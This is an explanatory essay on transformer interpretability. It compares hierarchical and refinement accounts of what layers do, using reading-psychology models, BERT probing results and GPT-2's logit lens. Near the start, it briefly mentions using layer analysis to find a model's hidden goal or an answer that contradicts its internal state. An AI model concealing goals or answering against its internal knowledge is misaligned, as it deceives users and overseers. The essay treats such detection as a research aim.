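# Do transformers build meaning bottom up, or refine guesses across layers?

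## Two accounts of what layers do, and the models of reading they resemble

Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family, from 2019, has 12 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, has 80. Each layer performs the same type of calculation on the numbers it receives from below, using its own settings, which are fixed by training. Researchers can inspect and change any of these numbers, but they still disagree about what the stack as a whole does.

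On the hierarchical account, each layer computes more abstract features from the features below it, so the model works out grammar from word identity, meaning from grammar, and its prediction from all of them. On the refinement account, the model has a rough prediction after a few layers, and each later layer corrects it slightly. Psychologists had a similar dispute about how people read. Some described reading as decoding from the letters upward, others as guessing and then using the print to confirm or correct the guess. Their arguments help frame the evidence on transformers, up to a point.

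Which account is right affects which layers to search for a hidden goal, or for signs that a model is about to give an answer its internal state contradicts. If a goal is an abstract feature built from simpler ones, there is no point searching the lowest layers for it. If an early layer already holds a draft of the final answer, comparing that draft with later versions may show the layer at which it changed.

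### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. Before it starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) for each token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows in terms of the residual stream. This is the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. If h(l) is the vector that arrives at layer l, and F is whatever that layer computes, then the next layer receives

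h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Because of the plus sign, a layer can only add to the vector, not replace it, although what it adds may cancel something already there.

F has two parts. The attention step combines information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions only, weighting some more than others. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Its first matrix holds many patterns, and each one that matches adds its own vector to the stream, in proportion to the strength of the match. F(h(l)) is shorthand, because attention makes the result depend on earlier positions too.

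At the top of the stack, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the results by their sum. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Because the layers only add to the vector and the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final score of any token as a sum, with one term for the original token vector and one for each component of each layer. Models also rescale the vector at several points, which complicates the sum but doesn't invalidate it. Lens methods rely on the same property to turn an intermediate vector into a ranked list of tokens, as though there were no further layers.

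A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this noun is plural". Most researchers take it to be a direction in the residual stream, with the feature more strongly present the further the vector points that way. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property off the internal vectors. For example, a researcher might collect the layer-10 vectors from thousands of sentences, train the classifier to tell which sentences have a plural subject, and test it on new ones. Success shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that any later layer uses it. Testing that requires a causal intervention, which means changing an internal vector during the forward pass and checking how the output changes. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) run a prompt and record the residual stream, then run it again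 with one layer skipped so that its input passes upward unchanged. They measure how much the later layers' contributions and the output probabilities change.

### What would make each account false

The update equation fits both accounts equally well, but they differ over what F adds. An example from *A Primer on the Inner Workings* illustrates the difference. After "A report about the Impressionists", the next word should be "has", even though the nearest noun is plural.

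If the hierarchical account is right, low layers mark "report" as a singular noun and "Impressionists" as a plural one. Higher layers use those marks and word order to identify "report" as the subject. A still higher layer combines "report is the subject" with "report is singular", and only then does the vector at the last position favour "has". Deleting the result about the subject would leave the agreement step without the input it needs.

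If the refinement account is right, the vector already favours verbs after a few layers, perhaps with "have" ahead of "has" because of the neighbouring plural. Each of the following layers then shifts some probability from "have" to "has", and if one were missing, the others would still shift most of it. Nobody has measured either sequence for this sentence, but they illustrate what a measurement would need to distinguish.

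A small piece of algebra from Ferrando and colleagues sharpens the contrast. Take a model with two layers, remove the feed-forward steps, and shrink each attention step to multiplication by a single matrix, A in the lower layer and B in the upper. With x for the input vector and U for the unembedding, the scores are

xU + xAU + xBU + xABU

The term xU bypasses both layers. In xAU and xBU, the input passes through only one layer. xABU is the only term in which the upper layer works on the lower layer's output. A model with dozens of layers has a vast number of such paths, some long and most of moderate length. On the hierarchical account, the long paths do work that the short ones cannot. At the opposite extreme, short paths do nearly all the work, and the network behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are added together, an idea that predates its use for transformers.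 Real layers are not linear, so the terms never separate this neatly.

The refinement account does not need to go to that extreme. A layer has to use an earlier guess to some extent in order to correct it, so a refining layer also depends on the layers below it. The accounts differ on whether the intermediate vector is a worse version of the answer or an ingredient of the answer that does not yet resemble it. Csordás and colleagues pose their question in nearly these terms, asking whether deeper models compose features into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

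They also propose using the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and what the stream already contains as a rough indicator of what the layer is doing. A value near zero suggests that the layer is writing a new feature, a positive value that it is strengthening an existing one, and a negative value that it is erasing one. They warn that models probably represent more features than the vector has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and the similarity is harder to interpret. They also warn that if a layer erases one feature while writing another, the measure will show only the erasure.

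Small updates in late layers are, on their own, little evidence for the refinement account, because they partly result from the architecture. In an untrained transformer, every attention and feed-forward step has, on average, an output of the same size, but the vector they add to keeps growing, so late layers change it proportionally less than early ones. Training could offset this by enlarging the late layers' weights, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Evidence for refinement would also need to show that the updates move an existing prediction toward the final one.

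Both accounts could be right about different layers of the same model. For example, it could compose features in its lower layers and refine a prediction in its upper layers.

### Decoding, guessing and interaction in human reading

Philip Gough (1972), in *One Second of Reading*, tried to list everything that happens in a reader during one second. The eye forms a brief visual image. The reader identifies the letters one at a time, converts them into an abstract phonemic form (roughly, the word's sound as the mental dictionary stores it) and uses that form to reach the meaning. Each stage works on the output of the previous one, and nothing runs from meaning back to letters. In Gough's terms, a child who can speak but not yet read lacks a scanner that recognises characters and a decoder that turns them into phonemic form. Gough saw the fundamental problem of reading research as specifying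 how letters lead to entries in the mental dictionary.

Five years earlier, Kenneth Goodman had described reading quite differently in *Reading: A Psycholinguistic Guessing Game* (1967). In his account, readers bring expectations about grammar and meaning to the text, sample enough print to test them, and revise them when the print does not fit. *Ending the Reading Wars* (Castles, Rastle and Nation, 2018) summarises the idea as readers using graphic, semantic and syntactic knowledge together to guess what a printed word means. A testable consequence is that good readers should be good guessers, who rely more on context and less on letters than poor readers do.

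Castles and her co-authors give this example: "Denise was stuck in a jam. She was worried what her boss would say." In Gough's model, the reader identifies "jam" by telling its letters apart from those of "jar" and "ham", while in Goodman's, the reader has already taken in "stuck in a" and hardly needs to look at the word. In both models, the reader still has to work out whether "jam" means traffic or fruit preserve, because the spelling is the same for both.

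David Rumelhart's *Toward an Interactive Model of Reading* (1977) let information flow in both directions at once between letters and meaning. Separate sources of knowledge, about letters, spelling, words, syntax and meaning, add hypotheses to a common store called the message center, and each source can support or undermine the hypotheses of the others. The message center resembles a transformer's residual stream, which every layer adds to and every later layer reads from. But Rumelhart's knowledge sources could return to the store repeatedly, while each layer runs only once per forward pass.

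*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) turned the idea into a working simulation. The simulation has nodes for visual features, for letters in each position of a four-letter string, and for whole words. A visual feature excites the letters that contain it and inhibits the rest. A letter excites the words that have it in the right place. Words inhibit one another, since only one of them can be on the page, and an active word sends excitation back down to its letters. At each time step, a node's new activation is its old activation, minus decay toward a resting level, plus the net effect of its neighbours. Common words have a higher resting level. When the net effect is positive, it shrinks as the node nears its maximum activation of 1.

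McClelland and Rumelhart built the model around an experiment that Gerald Reicher published in 1969. Reicher flashed a word, an unpronounceable string or a single letter, covered it with a patterned mask, and then asked which of two letters had been in a given position. Both options completed a word. After WORK, for instance, the choice might be between K and D, so knowing that the display was a word didn't help people choose. They still identified letters in words more accurately than letters in nonsense strings or letters shown alone. This is hard to explain with any model in which readers finish identifying the letters before their knowledge of the word has any effect.

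Yet the result does not favour guessing either. McClelland and Rumelhart cite a 1978 study in which James Johnston tested whether a letter is easier to see when the rest of the word leaves fewer options for it. Only S, C and W fit before -HIP, while 12 to 14 letters fit before -INK. If readers gained by narrowing down the candidates, the letter before -HIP should be much easier to see. Johnston found no such effect under the viewing conditions that produce a large word advantage. People also see letters more easily in pronounceable nonwords such as MAVE. In the simulation this happens because MAVE partly activates several real words, which reinforce the letters they share with it. With faint targets and a blank mask, however, the word advantage reverses, and people see single letters better than letters in words.

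In 1980, the psychologist Keith Stanovich added the assumption that a reader who is weak in one process will rely more on other sources of knowledge, at any level of processing. A child who decodes slowly may use the sentence to work out a word, while a fluent adult has little need to. This interactive-compensatory model reverses Goodman's prediction by treating heavy use of context to identify words as a symptom of weak decoding.

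### How the dispute fared

On this point the evidence went against Goodman. Stanovich reviewed the available experiments in 1980 and found that, beyond the earliest stage of learning, better readers are no more likely than weaker ones to use context to speed up word recognition. Better readers stand out because they recognise words quickly without context and have better general strategies for comprehension. One explanation is that a skilled adult recognises a word before a conscious expectation has time to form, so even a wrong expectation does no harm, while a slower reader is still working on the word when it forms.

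Teaching moved in the same direction, with more resistance. Goodman's view influenced the whole-language movement and later "three-cueing", in which beginners combine meaning, syntax and letter-sound cues to form a hypothesis about a word. Castles and her co-authors report that government reviews in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom between 2000 and 2006 showed a strong scientific consensus for phonics, the explicit teaching of letter-sound links, in the first stages of learning to read. Those reviews concern beginners and provide less evidence about what a fluent adult does in a quarter of a second. Gough's account of fluent reading is also partly wrong, since skilled readers learn to get from print to meaning without translating the print into sound.

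Durgunoglu's *A Comparison of the Two Versions of the Interactive-Compensatory Model of Reading* describes word recognition in the original version as basically a bottom-up process, with context contributing when something slows it. But slowness alone does not determine how much context contributes. Readers recognise a repeated word faster than a new one, yet context affects their recognition of it no less. Low contrast and asterisks between the letters both slow recognition, but only low contrast increases the help from context.

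Prediction also remains part of the science of skilled reading. The review *Prediction in reading* traces the eye-movement evidence to two experiments by Ehrlich and Rayner, who varied how easily readers could predict a target word. In one they placed the same word in different contexts, and in the other, different words in the same context. Readers skipped predictable words more often and spent less time on them. Pagán, Degno and colleagues (2025), in *Aging and word predictability during reading*, write that predictability has a major influence on word recognition and is central to the dominant models of eye movements in reading. It is unclear whether slow readers predict more than fast ones. *On forward inferences of fast and slow readers. An eye movement study* hypothesizes that predictability has a weaker effect in slow readers, and cites an earlier study in which proficiency made only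 a small difference.

Interactive models have lasted best. *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition* (McClelland, 2014) still describes versions of them as a basis for current work on perception. The long argument had conflated two claims: that expectations affect how people process a word, which is true, and that expectations replace decoding, which is mostly false for skilled readers. The same distinction applies to transformers, where finding a readable guess in an early layer would not show that the later layers have stopped building meaning.

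### Where the comparison fails

Gough's sequence resembles the hierarchical account, with letters in place of tokens, and Goodman's cycle of guess and correction resembles the refinement account. These resemblances hold overall but are misleading in at least three details.

The clearest difference is feedback. In the interactive activation model, an active word changes the state of its own letters, but in a transformer, layer 60 has no connection back to layer 10. Because attention draws on earlier positions, what layer 60 adds at the word "stuck" can reach layer 61 and above at "jam", but not layer 10. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the output, when the program picks a token and feeds it in as new input. Information also moves only forward to later tokens, so the vectors at "jam" are never affected by the boss in Denise's second sentence. A person can look back at "jam"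 and reinterpret it, whereas the transformer can only form the combined interpretation at a later position, leaving the vectors at "jam" unchanged.

Revision within a position is still possible, because a later layer can cancel or strengthen what an earlier layer wrote into the stream. In principle, a network with feedback that runs for ten cycles is equivalent to a ten-layer stack with the same weights in every layer, so a transformer could imitate a few rounds of Rumelhart's exchange without backward connections.

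Goodman's reader and a transformer also guess at different things. Goodman's reader guesses at words that are on the page and can check the guesses against the print. A transformer receives its input tokens already identified and predicts a token that is not in the input, and nothing arrives during the forward pass that could check the prediction. A vector in the middle of the stack therefore carries both information about the current token for later positions to use and material for predicting the next token. Decoding in Gough's sense corresponds, if to anything, to carrying information about the current token, while the refinement account concerns the prediction of the next one. A lens that ranks next tokens may miss much of what the vector holds about the current word.

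Depth in a transformer differs from time in human reading. A human reader slows down at a hard word, goes back to an earlier one, or starts the sentence again. A transformer sends "the" and "jam" through the same number of layers. It usually processes all the positions in a prompt in parallel, so the lowest layer finishes with the last word before the second layer begins on the first. The interactive activation model is a closer match to a transformer because it also computes each new state by adding to the old one. But it applies the same connections at every step and can run for as many steps as the modeller allows, while a transformer has different weights in each layer and a fixed number of layers. The middle layers are midway through the calculation for one token, and only experiments can show whether they match the middle of a human reader's half-second.

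### Four tests

The two accounts predict different results for experiments such as skipping a layer and looking for intermediate results. Skipping a layer should do lasting damage if later layers build on its output, because the error spreads to everything computed from it. It should do little damage if the remaining layers can still correct the model's guess, though the damage could also be small because the model computed the same result twice. The test for intermediate results uses questions with a hidden step. To name the capital of the country where the Rhine reaches the sea, a model might first identify the Netherlands and then Amsterdam. Csordás and colleagues explain that a layer can use only results from layers below it, so if the model composes the two steps, the second must take place in a later layer, and longer chains should use more layers. A model that has learned to associate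 the Rhine's mouth directly with Amsterdam doesn't need to identify the Netherlands first.

| Test | Hierarchical account | Refinement account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When does the output become readable? | Late, after the features it depends on are in place | Early in rough form, then steadily closer to the final distribution |
| In what order do kinds of information appear? | Simple before abstract, because the abstract is made from the simple | No fixed order; different kinds can sharpen side by side |
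| What does skipping one layer do? | Later layers lose an ingredient and the error spreads | Little, because the other layers still correct the prediction |
| Do intermediate results appear in sequence? | Yes, each in a lower layer than the step that uses it | Not necessarily; the answer can improve without them |

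## The order in which BERT's layers encode grammar and meaning

The hierarchical account came to language models from research on image recognition, where the evidence for it is unusually direct. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Each curve neuron takes most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layers below. Its weights are positive for detectors that lie along the arc at a similar orientation, and negative for detectors of the opposite orientation. In later layers, neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve neurons, neurons for dog heads combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a neuron for cars responds to windows above wheels. When the researchers set the curve neurons' weights by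 hand, following the pattern they had inferred, the neurons behaved much like the originals.

This is stronger evidence than an ordering of layers, because Olah and colleagues traced the connections from one feature to the next and showed that the network builds the later feature from the earlier one. But InceptionV1 has no residual stream, where each layer adds its output to the sum of earlier ones, so it is a poor guide to how a transformer would divide the work among its layers. InceptionV1 also doesn't always keep a feature in one neuron. In the layer after the car neuron, it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves neurons with little drawback as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Anyone looking for a car neuron in that layer would miss the feature, although later layers can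 still recover it.

### Probing BERT layer by layer

The best-known version of the hierarchical account for language concerns BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and its attention draws on words to both sides. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether these layers follow the order of traditional language software. Such software first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence into phrases and grammatical relations, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference).

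Their method, edge probing, puts all of these tasks into one format. A probe receives BERT's vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. Given "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", it should label "Pierre Vinken" as a person and the relation between "join" and "board" as verb and object. BERT's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

Tenney and colleagues located each task in the stack in two ways. One was to give the probe a weighted average of all the layers,

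v = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

where h₀ is the original token vector, h_L is the output of the top layer, and the weights s are positive and sum to 1. Training sets the weights and the scaling factor γ along with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, is the average layer number under these weights, so it is high when the probe relies mostly on upper layers.

The other was to train a series of probes, the lowest with access to h₀ only, the next to h₀ and h₁, and so on up the stack. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, the expected layer is

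Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose a probe scores 60 with the token vectors alone, 80 once layer 1 is added, and 84 with layer 2, then stays at 84 until layer 6 raises it to 90. The expected layer is (1×20 + 2×4 + 6×6)/30, or about 2.1. The calculation excludes the 60 points from the token vectors alone.

This ranking put the tasks in roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech lowest, followed by parsing, names, semantic roles and coreference. Many researchers took this to mean that BERT processes syntax in its lower layers and meaning in its upper ones.

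### Labels that change on the way up

In a less often quoted part of the result, Tenney and colleagues followed single sentences through BERT's layers, recording which label each probe rated most likely as it gained access to more layers. One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Up to about layer 3, the probe for names labels "toronto" as a place. Between layers 3 and 7 it switches to an organisation, which is correct, since the sentence is about a sports team and "smoked" means "beat". The probe for semantic roles already labels "toronto" as the one being smoked by layer 2 or 3.

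The supposedly higher-level decision comes first here, and the lower-level one changes afterwards. A plausible explanation is that a playoff opponent is a team, not a city, so once the vectors contain the role and the sporting context, later layers can correct the type of name. In the other published example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the changes happen roughly in pipeline order. The probe's labels for "today" change from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, while the probe assigns some probability to the role of agent in layers 6 to 9.

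Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions. The probes show when the revision happens, but testing whether high-level information causes it would require intervening on the information about Toronto's role. If the explanation is right, the lower layers make a provisional reading and the upper layers correct it. This matches the refinement account, except that the guess is about a word already in the input rather than the next token.

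### How much of the order survives

A task's expected layer is an average, so it can be late even when improvement begins early. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reexamined the 2019 results and found that for all eight tasks the largest single improvement falls within the first four layers of BERT-large. For six of them it falls in the first layer. The tasks differ mostly in what happens after that improvement. For the three most semantic tasks, including coreference, smaller improvements continue through all the layers. Equal improvements at each of the 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, so spreading improvements across the layers is enough to make a task rank later.

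The correlations fit this reading. A task's expected layer correlates at 0.93 with its place in the traditional pipeline, but the unevenness of its improvements across layers correlates almost as strongly, at −0.87. The centre of gravity correlates at only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. Niu and colleagues argue that the data would fit equally well if BERT handled surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel throughout its layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. "Coreference comes late" would then mean that coreference keeps improving through more layers, which fits the refinement account at least as well as the hierarchical one.

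They also re-examined *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019), in which Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah had probed each layer of BERT-base on ten tasks. The two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, peak at layers 3 and 4. The three syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic ones at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. The surface tasks therefore peak at clearly lower layers, but the syntactic and semantic peaks largely overlap. Accuracy on verb tense varies by no more than 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

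Niu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test. Three of the "semantic" tasks test tense and whether the subject and object are singular or plural, which are arguably matters of grammar. If these tasks are moved to the syntactic group, that group's peaks still run from layers 6 to 9, and the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. The evidence that BERT encodes grammar before meaning then looks better, but it is still weak because it includes only two semantic tasks.

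Because accuracy scores are unstable, Niu and colleagues built a new probe that learns, for each sentence, how heavily to weight each layer and word. They trained it from 20 random starting points. The layers it weighted most heavily again separated surface tasks from the rest, but barely distinguished syntax from semantics. The top-weighted layer also varied between sentences, and for one task the spread was 2.2 layers from one starting point and 0.8 from another. The word weights were much steadier. For example, the probe for subject number consistently concentrated its weight on the subject noun, whatever the layer.

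The distance between related words also affects the order in which BERT appears to process tasks. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, point out that a name usually occupies a few adjacent words, while a pronoun may be far from the person it refers to. They grouped the test examples for seven tasks by the number of words each example spans. For coreference, semantic roles and grammatical relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. When they compared examples of the same length, BERT-base resolved grammatical relations in lower layers than names at every length, but a test set with long relations and short names gave the opposite order. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

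The 196 rankings are a small share of the 5,040 possible for seven tasks, and some pairs of tasks keep their order at any length. But much of the apparent progression from grammar to meaning could come from easy examples being resolved before hard ones. A model that settled easy cases early and kept correcting the others would also show this progression.

There is more support for a narrower claim, that BERT builds the syntax of a single sentence bottom up. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this with a probe that learns a matrix B such that the distance between two transformed word vectors, ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖, matches the number of steps between the words in a grammatical tree. An algorithm then rebuilds the tree by joining the closest words. If BERT works bottom up, links inside phrases, such as "major" to "stir" in "The concert caused a major stir", should have a lower expected layer than the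 links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir". They did, for all four sentence types tested and in both sizes of BERT. Links from the main verb often span more words, though, so distance may explain part of the difference.

The same experiment connects this timing to whether BERT gets subject-verb agreement right. The test sentences put a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". Even when the final tree was correct, the main verb's links formed at different layers in sentences where BERT got the agreement right than in those where it failed. BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences, so its failures are a small sample.

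### What a successful probe shows

All these results depend on probes, and a probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the model's vectors don't encode linguistic structure. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be category 7 and "run" category 3. A probe of the same kind is trained to predict these labels, which it can do well only by memorising the label for each word. If it scores nearly as high on the control task as on the real one, its score on the real task is weak evidence that the vectors encode linguistic structure.

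Passing this check does not show that a layer built the information. The residual stream carries forward what the token vector contained at the start, so a probe may detect at layer 8 that "report" is singular even though no layer above 0 had to compute it. Niu and colleagues cite an argument from information theory that layers cannot add information about a sentence that was not in the input, and can only make it easier to extract. The expected layer partly addresses this problem by counting only improvements, but it does not show whether BERT itself uses what the probe extracts.

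### The order in left-to-right models

BERT can use the end of a sentence while processing the beginning, but DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, works from left to right. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) looked for the order in which DeepSeek-V3's layers encode grammar and meaning. They assembled about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also wrote a paraphrase of each original with the help of other language models. At each layer, they measured whether sentences whose vectors are close together have partners whose vectors are also close together. A score of 0 means the two arrangements are unrelated, and 1 means the nearest neighbours always match.

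For pairs with the same grammar, it was above 0.7 in every layer. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, rose to a high level in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the very end. Two smaller models, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the rise came earlier and was followed by a dip.

Grammar is therefore readable in earlier layers than meaning, which supports part of the pipeline account. But grammar stays readable through the top layer, so no single layer marks a switch from syntax to semantics. This measure also tests only a simple kind of grammar, the sequence of parts of speech. The original token vectors probably already mark "traveler" and "fox" as nouns, so the early layers could score well without parsing anything.

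Acevedo and colleagues went on to ask whether meaning depends on grammar. They averaged the vectors of all the sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a vector S, in which the grammar should remain while the various meanings cancel out. A similar average over translations into six languages gave a vector T for the meaning. They then removed S from a sentence vector X by subtracting its projection,

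X − (X·S / |S|²) S

and did the same with T. Removing the meaning left the grammatical similarity almost intact, while removing the grammar reduced the similarity between paraphrases, most of all in the central layers. That is what one would expect if the model builds meaning on top of grammar.

A second measure did not show this dependence. When the researchers used each sentence's vector to search for its paraphrase among all the others, the right one was in the top three 85% of the time, and 90% of the time after they removed the grammar from the vectors. They edited the vectors after recording them, not during a forward pass, so neither result shows what later layers would have done without the grammar.

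Penn, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, has since found an order that does not depend on probes. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compare the direction of each token's vector with the lengths of the other vectors in the passage. They call a token a repelling magnet if the vectors that point the same way tend to be shorter, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be longer. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, the repelling magnets are mostly function words such as "the" and "was", with correlations as high as 0.8. The pattern fades in later layers, and many magnets switch type in the middle layers.

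The implications for grammar are less certain, because function words are also the most common words in English and a network could separate them by frequency alone. Liu and colleagues have no firm explanation of why magnets form. In the left-to-right models, they also had to feed in each passage twice and measure the second copy, because a token cannot be affected by later tokens.

They did, however, run a causal intervention in BERT. They trained one copy to tag parts of speech and another to judge whether a film review is positive, then replaced the strong magnets' vectors with zeros. For comparison, they also zeroed the vectors of an equal number of random tokens.

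| Vectors set to zero | Part-of-speech accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repelling magnets, layer 1 | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Random tokens, layer 1 | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Attracting magnets, layer 12 | 90.2% | 69.6% |
| Random tokens, layer 12 | 92.9% | 90.4% |

This intervention is better evidence for early syntax and late semantics than any of the probes, because it shows that BERT uses the vectors. But the tasks differ in more than their linguistic level. Tagging needs an answer for every token, whereas classifying a review needs only one, and several words usually point to it. Nobody has yet repeated the intervention on the left-to-right models.

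### Readable but not used

In newer models there are clear cases where a probe can extract information that the model's answers do not reflect. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence and John in the second, so picking the noun nearest to "leave" gives the wrong answer for the second. The 48 test items, in English, Chinese and German, are split evenly between the two types.

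Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for 23 of the 24 "told" items but only 14 of the 24 "promised" items, little better than chance. A linear probe on its internal vectors got all 24 "promised" items right. The smallest Qwen3 model, which was tested with questions instead, got 25% of the "promised" items right, below chance, while the probe got about 90%. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models represent who is to leave but rely on a shortcut when they produce the answer.

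The size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only 24 items and the probe's figure is the best over all layers and several combinations of word positions, which inflates it. In the base version of Gemma 4 E4B there was almost no gap, because the probe reached only 60% across both types of item.

Lu and colleagues also applied each model's own unembedding to its intermediate vectors. On average over the tasks, this recovered the answer at least as often as the model gave it, but never more often than the probe did. In the instruction-tuned models, copying vectors from one forward pass into another gave preliminary evidence that the unembedding can recover the answer about ten layers after a probe can. Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's output, so an earlier vector may contain the answer in a form that the unembedding cannot convert into the right word.

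## GPT-2 read layer by layer with the logit lens

Lu, Wang and Huang applied each model's own unembedding to its intermediate vectors, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist made popular in 2020. The blog post, *interpreting GPT*, calls it the logit lens, after the scores (logits) that the unembedding produces. Most of the post's examples come from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples or training, and it shows which next token already scores highest at an intermediate layer.

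### How the lens works

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the update equation. If h is the vector that arrives at some layer, and F₁, F₂, … are the amounts that this layer and the ones above it will add, the model's final scores are

Norm(h + F₁ + F₂ + …) U

Here U is the unembedding, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The logit lens sets all the remaining additions to zero:

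lens(h) = softmax(Norm(h) U)

Here is the arithmetic for a toy model with three layers, vectors of two numbers, no normalisation and a vocabulary of three tokens. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 0.5) for "Rome". Multiplying a token's unembedding vector by the current state, number by number, and adding the products gives the token's score. The state (1, 1) therefore gives scores of 1, 1 and 0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities.

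| After layer | State | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" | Divergence from final prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.2 bits |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.6 bits |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the final distribution and q is the reading at that layer. It is zero when the two match and large when q gives very little probability to a token that is likely under p.

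The logit lens does not guarantee a pattern like the one in the table, which looks like a guess improving from layer to layer. Suppose layer 1 wrote its two numbers in the opposite order, as (0, 2), and layer 2 swapped them back before doing anything else. The output would be the same, but the lens would give "Paris" a probability of 0.67 after layer 1. Now suppose every state had a third number, and all three unembedding vectors had a zero in that position. That number would not affect the lens's reading, but layers 2 and 3 could still use it.

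### Early guesses in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and plotted the top-ranked token at each position for a series of layers. In the very lowest layers it is sometimes nonsense. Then come shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or the right style, and after them better ones. Some positions skip one of these phases. By the middle layers the model's eventual choice is usually near the top of the ranking, and the KL divergence from the final distribution shrinks fairly smoothly.

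The early guesses are often wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an", they include "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an early guess is "oreceptor", which would make the neuroscience term "autoreceptor", and higher layers replace it with the correct "oregressive". As the refinement account predicts, a continuation that fits the last few letters gives way to one that fits the topic. Later guesses are not always better. After "model with 175", the lens shows "million" and then a comma, but the next word is "billion".

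Two other examples fit the account less well. In one text, the phrase "when people say" appears twice, each time followed by "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word stays far down the ranking until the last few layers. In another, a passage repeats verbatim, and the lens shows the repetition only in the upper half of the layers, even after several repetitions. In both cases GPT-2 could copy the answer from earlier in the text, so a model that forms rough guesses early might be expected to find it early.

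All of this comes from plots of a few passages. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) credits the post with the idea that layers refine a guess, but notes that the post contains no quantitative evidence of the process.

### The "predictive space" conjecture

Before the first layer, the lens returns the input token itself. After the first layer it almost never does, and by KL divergence the reading is already closer to the final prediction than to the input. This early change surprised nostalgebraist most, because they had expected a gradual shift from resembling the input in the lower layers to resembling the output in the upper layers.

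The post suggests, explicitly as speculation, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", converting each input token into a rough prediction straight away and then refining predictions in light of other predictions. The reasoning is that the vector at each position starts as the input token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so any layers that keep it looking like the input token leave fewer layers for building the prediction.

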